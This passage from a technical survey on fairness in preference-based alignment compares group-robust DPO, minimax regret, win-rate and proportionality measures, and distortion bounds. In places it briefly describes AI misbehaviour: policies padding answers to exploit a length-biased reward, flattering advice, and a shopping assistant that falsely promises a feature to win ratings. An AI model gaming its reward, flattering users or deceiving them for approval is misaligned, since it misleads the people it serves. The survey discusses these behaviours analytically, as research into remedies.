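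The groups still compete for the model's capacity to learn. They share its parameters and training steps, so improving predictions for one group can worsen them for another. The minimum is taken over how well the model learns each group, and it has an effect only when the model cannot learn all of them perfectly.

### Synthetic groups and five countries

The first experiments used two artificial groups, 300 comparisons and a policy with only four adjustable weights. Ramesh and colleagues made the groups differ in size, at a ratio of 20 to 80, and in difficulty. A group was harder to learn if the responses in its comparisons were closer together in reward. By the paper's formulas, the two groups in the main version have the same true rewards, but the features that describe a response come in a different order for each group. The groups conflict only because the policy has to use one set of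 weights for both and can't represent both orderings at once.

The baselines were ordinary training and training that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. The team also tested a variant with a squared loss, based on identity preference optimization (IPO). Averaged over 20 random seeds, the group-robust versions had the lowest worst-group loss in the main experiments. Their lead over inverse-size weighting was small when the groups differed only in size and larger when they differed in difficulty, because inverse-size weighting corrects only for size and has no effect when the groups are equally large.

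Another version of the simulation, in the appendix, gives both groups the same features but different true rewards, so the policy cannot tell the groups apart. When the groups also differed in difficulty, the group-robust version of IPO still had a lower worst-group loss than the methods it was compared with. But its top-ranked responses had a lower true reward for the worst-off group than those from ordinary IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The group-robust version of DPO did best on both measures. Even in a simulation with known rewards, improving the fit to the worst group's choices did not reliably give that group better responses.

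The second experiment used real survey data from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions and the share of people in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using data from five of these countries.

| Country | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 572 |
| Egypt | 570 |
| India | 376 |
| China | 309 |
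| Japan | 712 |

The prompt named the country and asked for its people's opinion. The team first trained the model to give the option chosen most often in that country. They then made comparisons in which that option was preferred to another picked at random, and trained on these with both ordinary IPO and the group-robust version. Over five seeds, the group-robust version had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-predicted countries.

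Two countries started behind the others, and their weights rose during training. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of data would not explain why it started behind. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the base model.

The experiment is small. Only a tenth of the questions were used for testing, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a single question moves China's accuracy by three points. The experiment also provides little evidence about open-ended conversation. In a multiple-choice survey, the model's response is a prediction of what the group chose, so fit and agreement are nearly the same. When people judge long answers, a model can predict their choices well and still write answers they dislike.

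Using only the top option also erases disagreement within a country. If 40% of people choose one option, 35% a second and 25% a third, the first wins every comparison, and the choices of the other 60% are lost. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar problem in ordinary DPO, which favored the majority's preferences in a group over the minority's.

### Why equal loss is not equal service

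Suppose a group's members repeatedly compare the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. The best a model can do is to predict exactly that share. Its average loss is then the entropy of the split:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A model's loss on new choices from a group that splits 60/40 cannot fall below 0.673, while its loss on new choices from a group that splits 90/10 can fall to 0.325. A model could get below these limits on its training data by memorizing individual choices.

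Even when the model predicts both groups perfectly, the divided group has the larger loss, so group-robust training keeps raising its weight although the loss can't fall any further. If the groups are the same size and start with equal weights, the divided group's weight is typically more than 30 times the other's after 20 steps at a step size of 0.5, which Ramesh and colleagues used for their synthetic DPO runs.

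This disadvantages the united group. Its loss does not affect the maximum until it reaches 0.673, which happens when the model predicts 51/49 for the group's 90/10 split. The two groups' losses are then equal, even though the model predicts the divided group's preferences exactly and has learned almost nothing about the united group's. The objective treats every prediction for the united group between 51% and 99.9% as equally good.

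The squared loss used in the survey experiment has the same defect. Its floor is proportional to $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.96 for the divided group and 0.36 for the united one. The problem could not show up in that experiment because the top option won every comparison, which made each country look unanimous on every question. Real annotators disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, which would imply a log-loss floor of about 0.44 if every comparison had split them in the same proportion.

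Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that using the maximum group loss can be too conservative, and they propose mixing it with an ordinary average of the group losses. With two groups and an even mix, neither group's weight can fall below 25%, so the model keeps learning about the united group. They leave the choice of mix to future work. They also report that the method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn.

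### Measuring each group against its own best

A more direct remedy is to subtract each group's floor. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimizing the largest excess loss, where a group's excess is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for it:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\pi) - L_g^*\big)$$

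They illustrate the difference with a small estimation problem. One source always produces 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. A single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both means, and the loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Largest loss | Largest excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
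| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant one by 0.21. Minimizing the largest excess loss selects 0.3. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) shows the same pattern in simulations. As some groups became noisier, the worst-loss solution moved toward them, while the excess-loss solution did not move.

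In the earlier example, perfect predictions give both the divided and the united group an excess of zero. If the model predicted a 51/49 split for the united group, that group's excess would be about 0.35 and training would focus on it. Brodkey and colleagues make the corresponding criticism of group-robust DPO, that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best loss.

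The main difficulty is that nobody knows $L_g^*$ in advance. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) estimates it by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one. Five countries would need five extra models, and the model for a group with little data may be poor. The estimate of that group's best loss is then too high, which makes its excess look smaller than it is.

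*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in medicine, where the groups are patients who have had different tests. It estimates each group's best loss by nested cross-validation, which holds out one part of the data for evaluation and splits the rest again to choose a type of model. With five outer parts, five inner parts and three candidate types, that takes 80 training runs per group, which is feasible for small medical classifiers but would take a great deal of compute for language models. The method also lowers each estimate by a safety margin, which is wider for small groups because their averages are noisier. This raises a small group's estimated excess loss, so groups with less certain estimates get more weight. The full system cut the worst group's excess loss by up to 95% compared with earlier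 methods, although it also included a new way of sharing information between groups.

Minimizing the largest excess loss can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the largest excess is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second. The rule therefore picks the first model, even though the second looks clearly better, with less than half the loss on the second group and almost the same loss on the first.

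Excess loss can also mislead when the floor reflects the model's limits and not the group's disagreements. If a language model handles a group's language badly, its loss for that group may stay high even after the best training. The excess can then be zero while the group gets poor answers. The high raw loss at least makes the problem visible, and may be a reason to collect better data or start from a better model.

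### A group has to be learned before it can be served

Despite these problems, there is a good case for paying attention to the worst-fitted group, because every method that compares group rewards depends on having learned them. Suppose that, in the A, B, C example, group 2's reward model has learned nothing and gives every response 0.5. Always answering A then counts as a max-min policy, even though A is group 2's least favored response, because both estimated values are at least 0.5 and no policy can raise group 2's.

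Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identify this kind of weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which does poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. They address it by learning traits that the groups share, so that a small group benefits from the others' comparisons. The better fit is meant to improve the model's answers, and they report win rates up to 20% higher than those of MaxMin-RLHF.

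Giving every group the same amount of data does not ensure equal learning either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to align four base models with different demographic groups, using the same amount of data for each group. Afterward, the models matched every group's most common survey answers more often, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened on all five demographic dimensions. On income and marital status, the groups started almost level, and the low-income and never-married groups ended up best matched.

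*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains the reward model to rank responses with equal accuracy for every group. However, a reward model can match at most 60% of choices in a group that always splits 60/40, and up to 90% in one that always splits 90/10. To equalize accuracy at 60%, it would have to favor the second group's less popular response in more than a third of comparisons. A strict constraint would therefore make predictions worse for the second group without improving them for the first. The framework also allows a weaker constraint that requires equal accuracy only among people who share some other characteristic.

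The most recent test of group weighting found little benefit. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combined protections against three things changing between training and use: the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preferences themselves. With only the first protection switched on, their method is equivalent to that of Ramesh and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on the worst group after the mix of groups changed.

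| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary DPO | Group weighting only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.15 | 76.76 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.44 | 83.39 |

Across both models and all five test conditions, group weighting raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 0.35 points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, protection against changes in prompts had a much larger effect, reaching 80.43% in the same test, and all three protections together reached 81.65%. However, the groups were six clusters of similar texts rather than groups of people. The result is evidence that reweighting has little effect on such clusters, but its effect could be different for groups of people who give conflicting answers to the same prompt.

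## Equal agreement with each group's annotators

Many researchers measure people's agreement with a model's answers rather than fit, but they use "agreement" for at least four different measures.

### Four measures with one name

Accuracy is the share of a group's recorded comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. It measures how well the reward model fits those comparisons. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the group's annotators choose the policy's response over that of another policy, called the opponent. Rated endorsement is the average rating that annotators give the policy's responses, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". Match is how closely the policy's mix of answers resembles the mix that the group's members give.

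Suppose a group of patients compares a short and a detailed answer to a medical question. 60% slightly prefer the short answer, rating it 5 and the detailed one 4. The other 40% need the details, and rate the detailed answer 7 and the short one 1. The table compares three policies. The win rate is measured against an opponent that gives each answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. Match is the overlap between the policy's mix of answers and the patients' 60/40 split.

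| Policy | Win rate | Average rating | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always short | 55% | 3.4 | 60% |
| Short 60%, detailed 40% | 51% | 4.1 | 100% |
| Always detailed | 45% | 5.2 | 40% |

Each of the three policies ranks first on one measure. Accuracy is the same for all of them because it does not depend on the policy. A developer's promise of equal agreement for every group therefore means little until the developer names the measure.

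### Predicted endorsement in small groups

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, applied welfare functions to predicted endorsement two years before MaxMin-RLHF. The team, mostly at DeepMind, wanted a language model to write statements that people with different political views could accept. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and sorted them into 746 small groups. In each round, the members of a group read a question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and each wrote a short opinion. The rest of the round had four steps:

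1. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read one person's opinion at a time and predicted how far that person would agree with each candidate.
3. A welfare function combined the predictions into one score per candidate.
4. The group's members rated the highest-scoring candidate, along with candidates from other versions of the system, for agreement and for writing quality.

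Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart on a seven-point scale. To use power means as welfare functions, they assumed "for simplicity" that one person's predicted agreement is comparable with another's. Each person counted separately, so the majority's agreement could not replace a dissenter's.

In the main tests, which used the mean, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a prompted model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. Group members disagreed at the start of about half of the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 31.9% for the same language model without the selection step.

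The statements depended on what the members had written and were not merely bland. The team also tested this, by leaving some members' opinions out of the prompt without telling anyone. Those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of members whose opinions were included, but the two groups rated the writing quality almost the same.

In the experiment that Zhong and colleagues discuss, selecting statements by the mean, the product or the minimum made no reliable difference. Selecting by the minimum should have produced the best ratings from each group's least satisfied member, but in the only comparison with a clear difference, selecting by the mean did better on that measure. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean already favored statements that dissenters could accept, which left the other rules little to improve. Prediction error may also have contributed, because one bad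 prediction can decide the minimum, while errors partly cancel in a mean. The rule therefore mattered little when choosing among 16 statements with an imperfect predictor, but it could matter more when the options differ more sharply.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply the rule while generating the text. They represent each person by a language model prompted or trained with that person's views, and search word by word for the statement whose lowest score across these models is highest. The search improved the worst-off person's score compared with several baselines, including the Habermas Machine, which writes whole statements and then holds a vote on them. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a person's model would produce the text. This is an even less direct measure of endorsement, since people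 often agree with sentences they would never have written.

### Matching each country's answers

*APPA* applies worst-group ideas to the match between the model's answers and each group's. Its main experiments use the international survey data from the group-robust DPO experiment, with each country as a group, but the prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose instead of naming the country. The model writes one list of percentages for the answer options. All countries share that list, so moving it closer to one country's answers can move it further from another's.

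The survey data for many countries covers only some of the questions, so a second model, PluralLLM, predicts each country's percentages from a few examples of its answers. The country's reward is the similarity between this prediction and the policy's list, usually one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Nobody from the country judges the list. If PluralLLM's predictions for a country are wrong, training moves the policy toward the wrong percentages, and the evaluation counts the result as a success.

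The researchers compared three ways of combining the countries' rewards: the average, the minimum and a set of adaptive weights. The adaptive weights depend on a running average of each group's past scores, $h_g$:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

With two groups whose past scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 27% and 73%. The lower group gets most of the influence, but the other still counts. The method also tracks a fairness index over the set of questions $X$:

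$$\text{FI} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}\frac{1}{1+\text{CoV}(q)^2}$$

CoV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards on a question divided by their mean. When the index reaches 0.99, the method switches to a plain average. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

| Training | Fairness index | Average match | Worst country's match |
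| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.939 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Imitating the most common answer | 0.940 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| Average | 0.970 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Minimum | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.9994 | 0.861 | 0.843 |

The adaptive weights gave the highest match both on average and for the worst country, as they did for the other two models on this task. The minimum rule did slightly worse than plain averaging for the worst country. This can happen because the rule uses the lowest-scoring country on each question, while the last column shows the lowest of the countries' averages over all questions. The tables give no error bars, so differences this small may also be noise.

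The paper's headline gain, "up to 28%" for the worst group, comes from a harder task in which the model ranks the options. With Gemma-2-2B, the worst country's score was 0.359 under averaging and 0.461 under the adaptive weights. But the untrained model already scored 0.434, so most of the 28% arises because averaging lowered the score. The minimum rule sometimes did better than the adaptive weights. On a survey of US demographic groups, it gave the smallest model a higher average match, 0.823 against 0.780. On the ranking version of that survey, it also gave the worst group a slightly better score in two of the three models.

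An index near 1 shows that the groups' scores on each question are close together relative to their average. At 0.9994 the typical spread is about 2.5% of the average score, and at 0.939 it is about 25%. The index does not depend on whether the scores are high. If every group gets the same reward on a question, *APPA* sets that question's index to 1, even when the reward is zero. The index can also be 1 when a prediction matches neither of two groups. If 80% of one country and 20% of another answer yes to a question, a model that predicts 50% for both is equally far from each, so the index is 1.

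The index can also rise while the worst-off group falls further behind the average. In the table, the gap between the average country and the worst one grows from 0.010 before training to 0.018 after training with adaptive weights. A country that matches badly on some questions and well on others lowers the index but has an ordinary average. Training reduced this variation across questions, while the gap between the countries' overall averages grew slightly.

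Even the choice between a distance and a similarity changes the index. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), an earlier version of the work, defined one of its rewards as a distance, with 0 for a perfect match. *APPA* uses one minus that distance. For two groups at distances 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.90 with the first definition and 0.997 with the second. Srewa and colleagues compute a separate index for each of six match measures, so an index value is meaningful only with its measure.

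The results may not carry over to conversation either. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the percentages a model writes, the answers it gives when sampled many times, and the probabilities it assigns to each option are three different quantities. A model could learn to forecast survey results and still favor one country's views whenever a user asks an ordinary question.

### For and against equalizing agreement

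Agreement is attractive because developers can observe it. They can show people the model's responses and ask for their judgments, without first settling what makes a life go well. Using agreement also respects those judgments. If a group's members reject certain responses, a developer needs a strong reason to give them those responses anyway for their own good. Finally, a win rate of 50% means that a group likes the policy and its opponent equally, whereas a fitted reward has no such natural reference point.

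People can judge badly, as the misinformed students did in the Pell Grant example. Someone who favors agreement can reply that we should inform the annotators before they choose. The annotators would still make the decision, but this costs more than collecting quick comparisons.

Win rates also don't measure how strong people's preferences are. In the medical example, the policy with the highest win rate has a lower average rating than either of the others. Ratings measure strength only if people use the scale in the same way, and some people give a 7 far more readily than others. Strength can also be left out deliberately, as in elections, which count mild and strong preferences equally, partly because voters could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating. The argument for doing the same with win rates is most convincing when no group has much more at stake than the others.

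The dependence on the opponent is harder to remove. In the A, B, C example, a policy that always gives the compromise, B, wins 38% of the time with group 1 and 62% with group 2 when the opponent always answers A. When the opponent always answers C, the figures are reversed, so the worst-off group changes even though the policy and everyone's preferences stay the same. The GPT-4 win rates reported for MaxMin-RLHF are measured against the original Tulu2-7B, so they measure each group's improvement over that model and cannot show that the groups ended up equally satisfied.

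Averaging over many opponents makes the result depend on which opponents the developer includes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list this among the weaknesses that standard preference learning shares with the Borda count, where adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner. Suppose that 60% of people prefer X to Y, and the developer adds a slightly worse version of Y that everyone ranks just below the original. X beats both versions 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and its own copy every time, so Y comes first with an average win rate of 70%. Ratings also depend on which responses are included because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, people cannot endorse a view that none of the candidate responses contains. The practical response is to fix the opponent and the candidates in advance and publish them. If the opponent is the model that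 people already use, the win rate shows whether each group gains from the change.

A policy can also satisfy only the majority of a group. Among the patients, a policy that always gives the short answer wins 60% of comparisons against one that always gives the detailed answer, but the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. A developer could bring every group to the same 60% while leaving out a large minority of each in this way. Matching the full distribution of answers helps, but a good overall match can still leave people out. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The overlap is 90%, yet the model gives no weight to the answer that 10% of the group chose. Using smaller groups would overlook fewer people. Treating each person separately, as Bakker and colleagues did, would overlook no one, but this works for five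 people and not for a model with millions of users.

### Shares in proportion to support

Some researchers instead want each view to appear in the model's answers about as often as people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani note that raising the worst-off group's welfare does not necessarily preserve disagreement in these proportions.

Suppose there are three groups of equal size. Two want X and the third wants Y, and each group has a value of 1 when it gets its way and 0 otherwise. Maximizing the average means always answering X. The max-min objective splits the answers evenly between X and Y. The Nash-welfare objective answers X two-thirds of the time, in proportion to its support. Blair and Larson use the more general fact that a lottery over statements that maximizes Nash welfare lies in the "core", which means that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members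 better off and none worse off. But these proportions depend on the number of groups, so if a researcher merged the two groups that want X, X's share would fall to a half.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid group labels altogether. They argue that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so labels are an unreliable guide to preferences. Their method trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it:

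$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = \Pr_{i}\big[\,y_1 \succ_i y_2 \mid x\,\big]$$

The left side is the total weight $\alpha_j$ of the models that score $y_1$ higher, and the right side is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator $i$ prefers it. For the medical question, a reward model with weight 0.6 that favors the short answer and one with weight 0.4 that favors the detailed answer are together perfectly calibrated. Developers can then train one policy per reward model. After that, they can draw from the policies according to their weights, show users several answers, or let each user pick a policy.

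Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can be nearly calibrated. A number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$. They also show that researchers can remove extreme reward models from the set with a limited loss of calibration.

The team tested a practical version on four datasets, adding reward models one at a time so that each corrected the errors of those before it. In many cases, two to four models together already had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model that always backs one side. Accuracy would have been the wrong measure, because always predicting the majority maximizes it. But that single model is a fairly easy benchmark to beat. On a 60/40 question, it has a squared error of 0.16, while an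 ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express the split exactly with a score gap of 0.41. The advantage of using several reward models is that the policies trained on them can keep giving both answers.

Pairwise calibration does not guarantee that each response appears as often as people rank it first. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of a third of the people in the second, and no amount of pairwise data can distinguish the two.

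*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works within this limit. It defines a group as everyone with the same favorite response, and requires each response's probability to be at least some fraction $\alpha$ of its supporters' share of the population, where a fraction of 1 is perfect proportionality. The method first finds an upper bound on each response's support. Anyone whose favorite is A prefers A to every other response, so A's supporters cannot outnumber the people who choose A in the pairing where it does worst. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its bound. With only two responses, this reproduces a 51/49 split, whereas standard training without a penalty gives all the probability to the response that 51% prefer. In the example with two opposite rankings, all three bounds are 50%, so the policy answers A, B and C a third of the time each.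 The supporters of A and the supporters of C each make up half the population, so each group gets two-thirds of its proportional share. With three responses, no method that relies on pairwise choices can guarantee more than that for every population.

Proportionality conflicts with high win rates. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee proportionality and also always choose a response that beats every other one head-to-head. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, standard preference learning had a win rate of 78% against random recommendations and a proportionality of 0, meaning it never recommended some people's favorite movie. The proportional method had a win rate of 60% and a proportionality of 0.49. A setting in the proportional method gradually moves its results toward those of standard preference learning. In a test with a three-billion-parameter language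 model and simulated preferences about colors, DPO reached a win rate of 86% with a proportionality of 0, while the proportional version reached 62% and 0.09. The trade-off was much weaker on a dataset of general instructions, where another language model judged which group each response suited.

The definition counts only favorites, so a policy can be perfectly proportional without ever producing a compromise that everyone ranks second.

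## Equal well-being of each group's members

People can endorse a policy that leaves them worse off, so equal agreement does not guarantee equal well-being. Papers on max-min and Nash-welfare training often use the economists' words "utility" and "welfare" for what they maximize. The group reward, however, comes from choices between pairs of responses, and reading it as a measure of how the group's members fare takes five premises:

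1. The score predicts what the group's annotators would choose.
2. Their choices reflect their preferences.
3. Getting what they prefer is good for them.
4. The annotators stand for everyone whom the responses affect.
5. Judging a response stands for living with its effects.

### Where the premises fail

A reward model's score can stop predicting people's choices once training changes the responses. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, point out that a reward model reflects people's values only in the situations annotators saw. Suppose the longer answer in a group's comparisons is usually the more informative one. A reward model that scores length alone then predicts most of the group's choices. Training on that reward teaches the policy to pad its answers, which raises the group's reward without making its members better off.

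People can also choose against their own preferences, as the low-income students in the Pell Grant example did when they rejected the answer that would have helped them pay for college. If the same people made more comparisons, they would repeat the mistake.

Satisfying even a well-informed preference may be bad for the person who has it. After a quarrel with a friend, someone may sincerely prefer the answer that takes their side. In an article from Stanford University (2026), the researcher Myra Cheng worries that flattering advice will weaken people's social skills, because some friction is good for relationships. Some philosophers would reply that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, which makes the premise true by definition. But many of them count only the preferences that people would have if they were fully informed and had reflected, and a quick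 comparison of two responses doesn't reveal those.

The annotators may not be the people affected. If landlords compare drafts of an eviction letter, the group reward reflects the landlords' preferences and leaves out those of the tenants who receive it. In the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiment, GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, so the groups had no members who could fare well or badly.

Finally, people usually judge a response before they know what follows from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI ...* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation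 and again two weeks later. The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being over casual conversation, even though following advice is a stronger endorsement than clicking on the better of two responses.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. An annotator who rates a response right away must predict the outcome, and the response itself can distort that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant that falsely promises a feature might get a good rating before the product arrives and a bad one afterward. The method has a model simulate the outcome before collecting the judgment. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way served users' underlying utility better than models trained on immediate feedback. The remedy depends on the simulation's accuracy, and it does not help when people misjudge their own interests even in hindsight.

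### Welfare, resources or capabilities

If all five premises held, the group reward would measure how far people get what they themselves judge to be good for them. Whether that is the right thing to equalize is a question the economist Amartya Sen raised in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, which compared three answers. Welfare, or utility, is a person's happiness or the satisfaction of their desires. Resources are what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as income, rights and opportunities. Capabilities, Sen's own proposal, are what a person is able to do, such as moving about, getting enough food and taking part in community life.

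Sen's main example is a person with a disability. If each extra dollar brings this person less happiness because of the disability, a rule that maximizes total utility gives them less money than others. A rule that equalizes utility gives them extra money only if they are unhappy, so a cheerful person, or one who has learned to expect little, gets no help. A rule that equalizes income gives them the same as everyone else, even though getting around costs them more. Sen concluded that all three rules overlook what the person needs in order to do ordinary things.

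The same differences arise with a language model. Suppose two groups of tenants ask how to get a landlord to repair the heating, and the model gives everyone the same detailed answer. One group reads the language fluently, while the other is still learning it and is used to getting little help.

| | Fluent readers | Learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Relevant facts in the answer | 10 | 10 |
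| Able to file a complaint afterward | 90% | 40% |

The groups have equal resources and, if satisfaction measures welfare, equal welfare, but their capabilities are unequal. Under a max-min objective that uses satisfaction, no group here is worst off. An objective that uses capabilities would push the model toward giving the learners simpler answers or offering to draft the complaint.

Equalizing capabilities requires someone to choose which ones count and how much. Sen accepted that these weights would depend on the culture. A developer who set them for millions of users would sometimes have to overrule those users' choices. Group rewards avoid that problem, which is a practical reason to use them even though they measure welfare imperfectly and do not measure capabilities.

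### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Suppose that every response does have a true utility for every user. Researchers can then ask how much of that utility a method loses because it sees only choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this for average utility. In their model, user $i$ assigns each response a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

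$$P_i(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))}}$$

The choice-consistency parameter $\kappa$, written $\beta$ in their paper, is the same for everyone. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time at $\kappa = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\kappa = 4$.

Distortion is the average utility of the best attainable policy divided by the average utility of the learned one, so 1 is perfect. A method's guarantee is its distortion in the worst possible population, given unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

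$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$. In the second case, even the best method can end up with less than half of the attainable average utility. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, which corresponds to $\kappa \approx 4.6$ and a bound of 2.34.

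More consistent choices make the bound worse because inconsistency carries information about how much people care. Someone who picks a response 60% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 95% of the time. If everyone always chose the response they liked better, mild and strong preferences would look identical. But when choices are very inconsistent, a method needs far more of them to learn anything.

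A small population shows how the loss arises. Let $\kappa = 4$, and suppose that one response is special. To 17% of users it is worth 1, and every other response is worth 0. To the remaining 83% the special response is worth 0, and every other response is worth 0.1. When the special response meets any other one, the minority picks it 98.2% of the time and the majority picks it 40.1% of the time:

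$$0.17 \times 0.982 + 0.83 \times 0.401 = 0.50$$

Two ordinary responses also split evenly, because every user values them equally. So every comparison splits evenly, and no amount of data from one-time annotators is enough to identify the special response. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.17, against 0.083 for any other. A method that can only guess among the 100 responses averages 0.084, a distortion of about 2.03.

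Group labels would solve this problem. If researchers knew who belonged to the 17%, they could fit a separate reward model to each group. The minority's model would score the special response 4 points above the others, and the majority's would score it 0.4 points below. Dividing both by $\kappa$ recovers the true differences of 1 and 0.1. The best argument for reading separate group rewards as well-being is that they keep information about intensity that pooling destroys. This argument assumes that members of a group have the same utilities and that both groups choose equally consistently. When a group's members disagree, pooling their choices can destroy the same information within the group.

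Distortion measures the loss of average utility, so a policy can have low distortion and still be unfair. If the true utilities are known and the two groups count equally, the max-min policy gives the special response one time in 11. Both groups then get 0.09, so the average is also 0.09 and the distortion is 1.87. The Nash-welfare policy gives the special response half the time, which gives the minority 0.5 and the majority 0.05, with a distortion of 1.34. Always giving the special response has a distortion of 1 but gives 83% of users zero utility. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population.

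### Which training method comes closest

One method reaches the bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, which is the von Neumann winner that Zhong and colleagues also consider. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game and has nothing to do with the Nash-welfare product. Write $U(\hat\pi)$ for the average utility of the learned policy and $U(\pi^*)$ for that of the best permitted one. The learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one, since otherwise the best one would beat it. Gölz and colleagues then bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns a win rate into a statement about utilities:

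$$0 \;\le\; P(\hat\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\Big(\tfrac14\,U(\hat\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}} - \frac12\Big)$$

Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\hat\pi) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which is the bound above. The result holds for any reference model and any limit on how far the policy may move from it.

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a limit on the distance from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 1.17 at $\kappa = 1$ and 4.30 at $\kappa = 4$. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, depending on how developers draw the pairs.

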